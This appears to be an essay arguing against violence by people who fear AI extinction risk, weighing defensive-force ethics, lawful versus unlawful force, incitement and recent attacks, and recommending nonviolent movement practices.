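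Some philosophers think that the constraint against killing no longer holds when enough lives are at stake. Killing one innocent person might be permissible, for example, if it were the only way to save a million. Extinction would pass any such threshold, but the exception is plausible only when the killing would almost certainly prevent the disaster. If a tiny chance of preventing a huge disaster were enough, the constraint would protect nobody, because people can always imagine some chance that a killing would save the world.

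Activists who reject violence only because it wouldn't work seem to imply that it would be fine if it did. *Terrorism is bad actually* mentions "the obvious deontological reason" against terrorism, meaning that killing people is wrong whatever the results, and then discusses other reasons. One reader replied that the deontological reason was the only real one. Another thought the claim that terrorism never works was especially weak, because people later call successful terrorists liberators. The second reader overstates the point, but a movement's opposition to murder shouldn't depend on whether terrorism has worked in the past.

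### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky opposes violence by individuals but wants governments to enforce a ban on superintelligence, by force if necessary. He considers these positions consistent because lawful force, when it works as it should, is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few known sources, such as a city and a country, whose rules people can learn. Someone who doesn't want the police to arrest them for building superintelligence can decide not to build it. People can't protect themselves in this way from a stranger who has privately decided that their work deserves death.

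This is why people who fear violence in the street may feel safe when someone proposes a new law, even one that would imprison offenders. Legislators also have to debate the law in public, courts can review it, and a later legislature can repeal it, whereas a wrongful shooting can't be reversed.

*Terrorism is bad actually* adds that many people throughout history have believed their cause would save the country or the world, and some were right. If all of them had used violence and society had failed to restrain them, everyone would have been worse off, including those who were right. Anyone who claims a right to kill because their cause is the most important has to grant the same right to others equally sure of theirs, including people who think delaying AI will cause millions of deaths.

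The distinction between lawful and unlawful force has limits. Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a lord takes most of a peasant's harvest. A reader objected that states can also be unpredictable and violent, while people outside the state can defend settled rules. In the English Civil War, Parliament justified fighting Charles I by accusing him of violating established norms. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best in countries with functioning courts and elections, including those where the leading American and British AI companies operate.

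In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike to enforce a treaty. This was not a disguised call for terrorism, as some opponents claimed, because he was describing a threat that states would announce in advance and hope never to carry out. But giving a country notice doesn't make an attack on it lawful. International law generally forbids such attacks except in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, and a country that never signed the treaty could fairly question the others' authority over it. Someone can reject the charge of terrorism and still think the proposal is too dangerous.

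### The ethics of defensive harm

Most people who oppose violence over AI think that a bystander may use force to stop a murderer, so they need to explain why the same principle wouldn't permit force against people who impose a lethal risk on everyone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay held that such force is sometimes permissible. The reader argued that people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves, and that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone".

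Accounts of justified defence usually include some version of these conditions:

1. **Liability:** the person who suffers the force has lost the usual protection against it by being responsible for an unjust threat.
2. **Imminence:** the threat is so close that waiting would be too late.
3. **Necessity:** no less harmful way of stopping the threat is available.
4. **Proportionality:** the force isn't excessive compared with the harm it prevents.
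5. **Prospect of success:** the force has a reasonable chance of preventing the harm.

Knocking down a man who is about to stab a stranger meets all five conditions. An attack on people who build AI would fail several of them, even if the protesters are right about the danger.

Defenders of force have the most to say about the liability condition. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people can be liable to defensive force even when they mean no harm, if they chose to do something risky and it then threatens an innocent person. In his example, a careful driver's well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian because of a freak accident. Other philosophers think this is too harsh on the driver. But even McMahan's view wouldn't justify attacking drivers for setting out on a journey.

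Defenders of force can reply that a 10% chance of extinction is more like aiming a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping stranger than like an ordinary journey. A bystander may use force to stop the gunman from pulling the trigger, even though the gun probably won't fire. So if the protesters' estimate is correct, the fact that AI companies impose only a risk doesn't rule out liability to defensive force. But responsibility for that risk is spread among thousands of employees, investors and officials, many of whom joined the work to make it safer. An executive's family, neighbours and guards aren't liable at all.

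Imminence matters mainly as a sign that no other way out remains. A captive whose kidnapper plans to kill her on Friday may fight her way out on Monday if that is her only chance to escape. AI protesters still have other options, because companies have to make many more decisions before anyone can build a superintelligence, and legislators, judges, voters and employees will have opportunities to influence those decisions.

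For the same reason, violence isn't necessary. Even if lawful efforts are too slow, violence is necessary only if it would stop the threat. Knocking the revolver out of the gunman's hand ends the danger to the sleeper, but attacking any executive or researcher wouldn't end the danger from AI, because other people would carry on the work.

Enormous stakes could help to satisfy only the proportionality condition, which compares the force used with the harm it would prevent, not with the worst harm anyone fears. If an attack doesn't make extinction less likely, even a minor injury is disproportionate.

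Violence against people most clearly fails the condition that defence have a prospect of success, though philosophers disagree about whether defence must always meet it. Many would allow a murder victim to strike back at a much stronger attacker, even if the blow couldn't save her, because she may assert her dignity against someone who is wronging her. The reader who imagined buying a month of normalcy made a similar point, that many people see "a futile blaze of glory" as dignified. But the murder victim knows who is killing her and endangers nobody else. Someone who committed a futile attack over AI would be acting on a disputed forecast, and would endanger bystanders and probably the cause.

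The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had a strong justification for political violence, and their circumstances were very different from those of people worried about AI. Hitler's government had abolished free elections and was murdering people in vast numbers, so the officers knew the harm was real without relying on a forecast. They also planned to take over the government and end the killing. People worried about AI can vote, sue, march and publish, and an attack on an AI company would give them no power over what governments or other companies did next.

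### Reasons to distrust an argument for violence

Someone who has followed these arguments and still thinks violence is justified should suspect their own reasoning. One reason is statistical. Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and 100 frightened people independently consider committing one. If each has a 99% chance of judging correctly, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will get it wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who made the worst mistake, and may experience that mistake as unusual courage or clarity.

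Nearly everyone who shares the fear of extinction rejects violence, and their view is important evidence because many of them have thought about the problem for years and badly want a solution. The public consensus is probably somewhat stronger than the private one, though, because few people will argue for terrorism under their own names. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct the post's mistakes. The author had asked two AI systems to find errors but declined to write out the best case for violence, fearing that someone would quote it out of context. That caution is understandable, but it leaves some of the published arguments against violence less well tested than they could be.

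Fear, anger and despair also distort judgement, and frightened people find it particularly hard to assess an argument that makes them feel important. Serious mental illness can make assessing one impossible. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic in April, as his lawyer says, even careful reflection might not have shown him that he was ill.

Even a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has good reason to follow a firm rule against killing instead of calculating each time. An error in that calculation is far worse when it leads to a killing, which can't be undone, than when it leads to a blockade that delays some people for a morning. An exception would have been right in rare cases, like the plot against Hitler, but far more people wrongly believe they have found one than really have. Anyone who begins to find arguments for violence persuasive should take that as a sign to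 stop and talk to someone they trust outside the movement, ideally a doctor or therapist.

### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

After the April attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the protest groups, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. She cited a documentary in which Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, urges activists to see extinction as an urgent threat, but accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

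None of this comes close to incitement under American law. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Constitution protects even speech that advocates lawbreaking, unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't advocate breaking any law.

Protest groups would be wrong to dismiss the separate question of whether such warnings make violence more likely. Moreno-Gama had allegedly written about the danger AI poses to humanity. In December 2025 he posted on PauseAI's forum, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." If the allegations are true, his beliefs about extinction probably influenced whom he chose to attack, even if illness explains why he attacked anyone.

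But there were other influences. KRDO reports that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. That killing had nothing to do with superintelligence. Platformer reports that days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". People can evidently become violent over AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The Dossier counted a second incident near Altman's home that weekend as another attempt to target him, but OpenAI said it was unrelated.

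There are too few cases to estimate how much the warnings contributed. Tens of thousands of people have joined the movement and almost none have been violent, so belief in the danger rarely leads to violence, though it may still contribute in some cases.

The heads of AI companies, as well as protesters, have warned about the dangers of AI. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but in 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer asks why the public should be calm if the people building the technology meant what they said. If frightening statements about AI make speakers responsible for violence, the heads of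 the companies share that responsibility.

A better test is whether a warning is honest and well supported. Suppose a chemist announces that a factory is poisoning the town's water, and a resident then assaults the owner. If the chemist had good evidence, the resident is to blame, and the chemist's silence would have left the town worse off. Yudkowsky similarly argues that society shouldn't let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. He also accepts that leaders have some duty to ask their followers to be peaceful.

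Speakers can warn people without supplying a justification for violence. David Krueger was supporting a nonviolent protester when he compared the companies to a gunman, but most people think force is justified against a gunman. The comparison also suggests that one person could end the danger with a single act. A speaker who says that companies are taking an unacceptable risk, and that governments should stop them, gives an equally alarming warning and proposes a remedy that might work.

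Opponents of the movement have a responsibility here too. Some taunt people who fear AI by saying they would be violent if they really believed what they say. *Terrorism is bad actually* argues that such remarks are almost never made in good faith, though some people do draw the inference out of real fear. Yudkowsky tells young activists that those who taunt them expect to benefit from the violence. Some taunters may not have thought that far ahead, but the advice is good. It is reckless to oppose a belief by repeating that it logically leads to violence, because some of the people listening already hold that belief.

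### What movements can do

PauseAI argues that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but no study has tested it among AI activists, and both groups have an interest in believing it. Organising also didn't have this effect on Kirchner, who helped run a nonviolent organisation and had close colleagues in it. Moreno-Gama had much less contact with other activists and might have benefited from more.

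Stop AI's experience with him shows a difficulty with strict forum rules. A ban on discussing violence keeps a group from treating it as a normal option and gives newcomers a clear answer. But someone seriously considering violence may go quiet, as he did, and then nobody in the group knows what they are thinking. Moderators should enforce the ban in public and also have someone, preferably with mental health training, contact the person privately. Volunteers can't be expected to diagnose strangers or watch everyone who joins a public forum, but they can notice when a person asks whether violence is allowed.

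The Kirchner case suggests that ordinary controls on money and authority also matter. The group says he could not get the funds because another member refused to hand them over. A group that expects some members to be under severe strain should make sure no founder can spend its money alone and members can remove a leader who abandons nonviolence.

Expelling someone doesn't end the danger, and may increase it if the person loses their only friends. Members who believe a colleague might hurt someone should tell the police and warn the people at risk, even if this embarrasses the movement. At least one AI safety advocate called AI companies' security teams about Kirchner after he disappeared. Groups should also preserve evidence. After the April attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting the suspect's messages, as is usual for a ban, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might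 need them.

Governments and companies can also reduce the danger by listening to peaceful critics. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how factory owners introduced machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. He recommends engaging with groups that criticise AI, and warns that ignoring them can cause resentment. Officials shouldn't make concessions to anyone who threatens violence, since that would encourage more threats. But they can meet peaceful critics, answer their arguments and hold votes on their proposals, to give frightened people a reason to believe that lawful protest can work.
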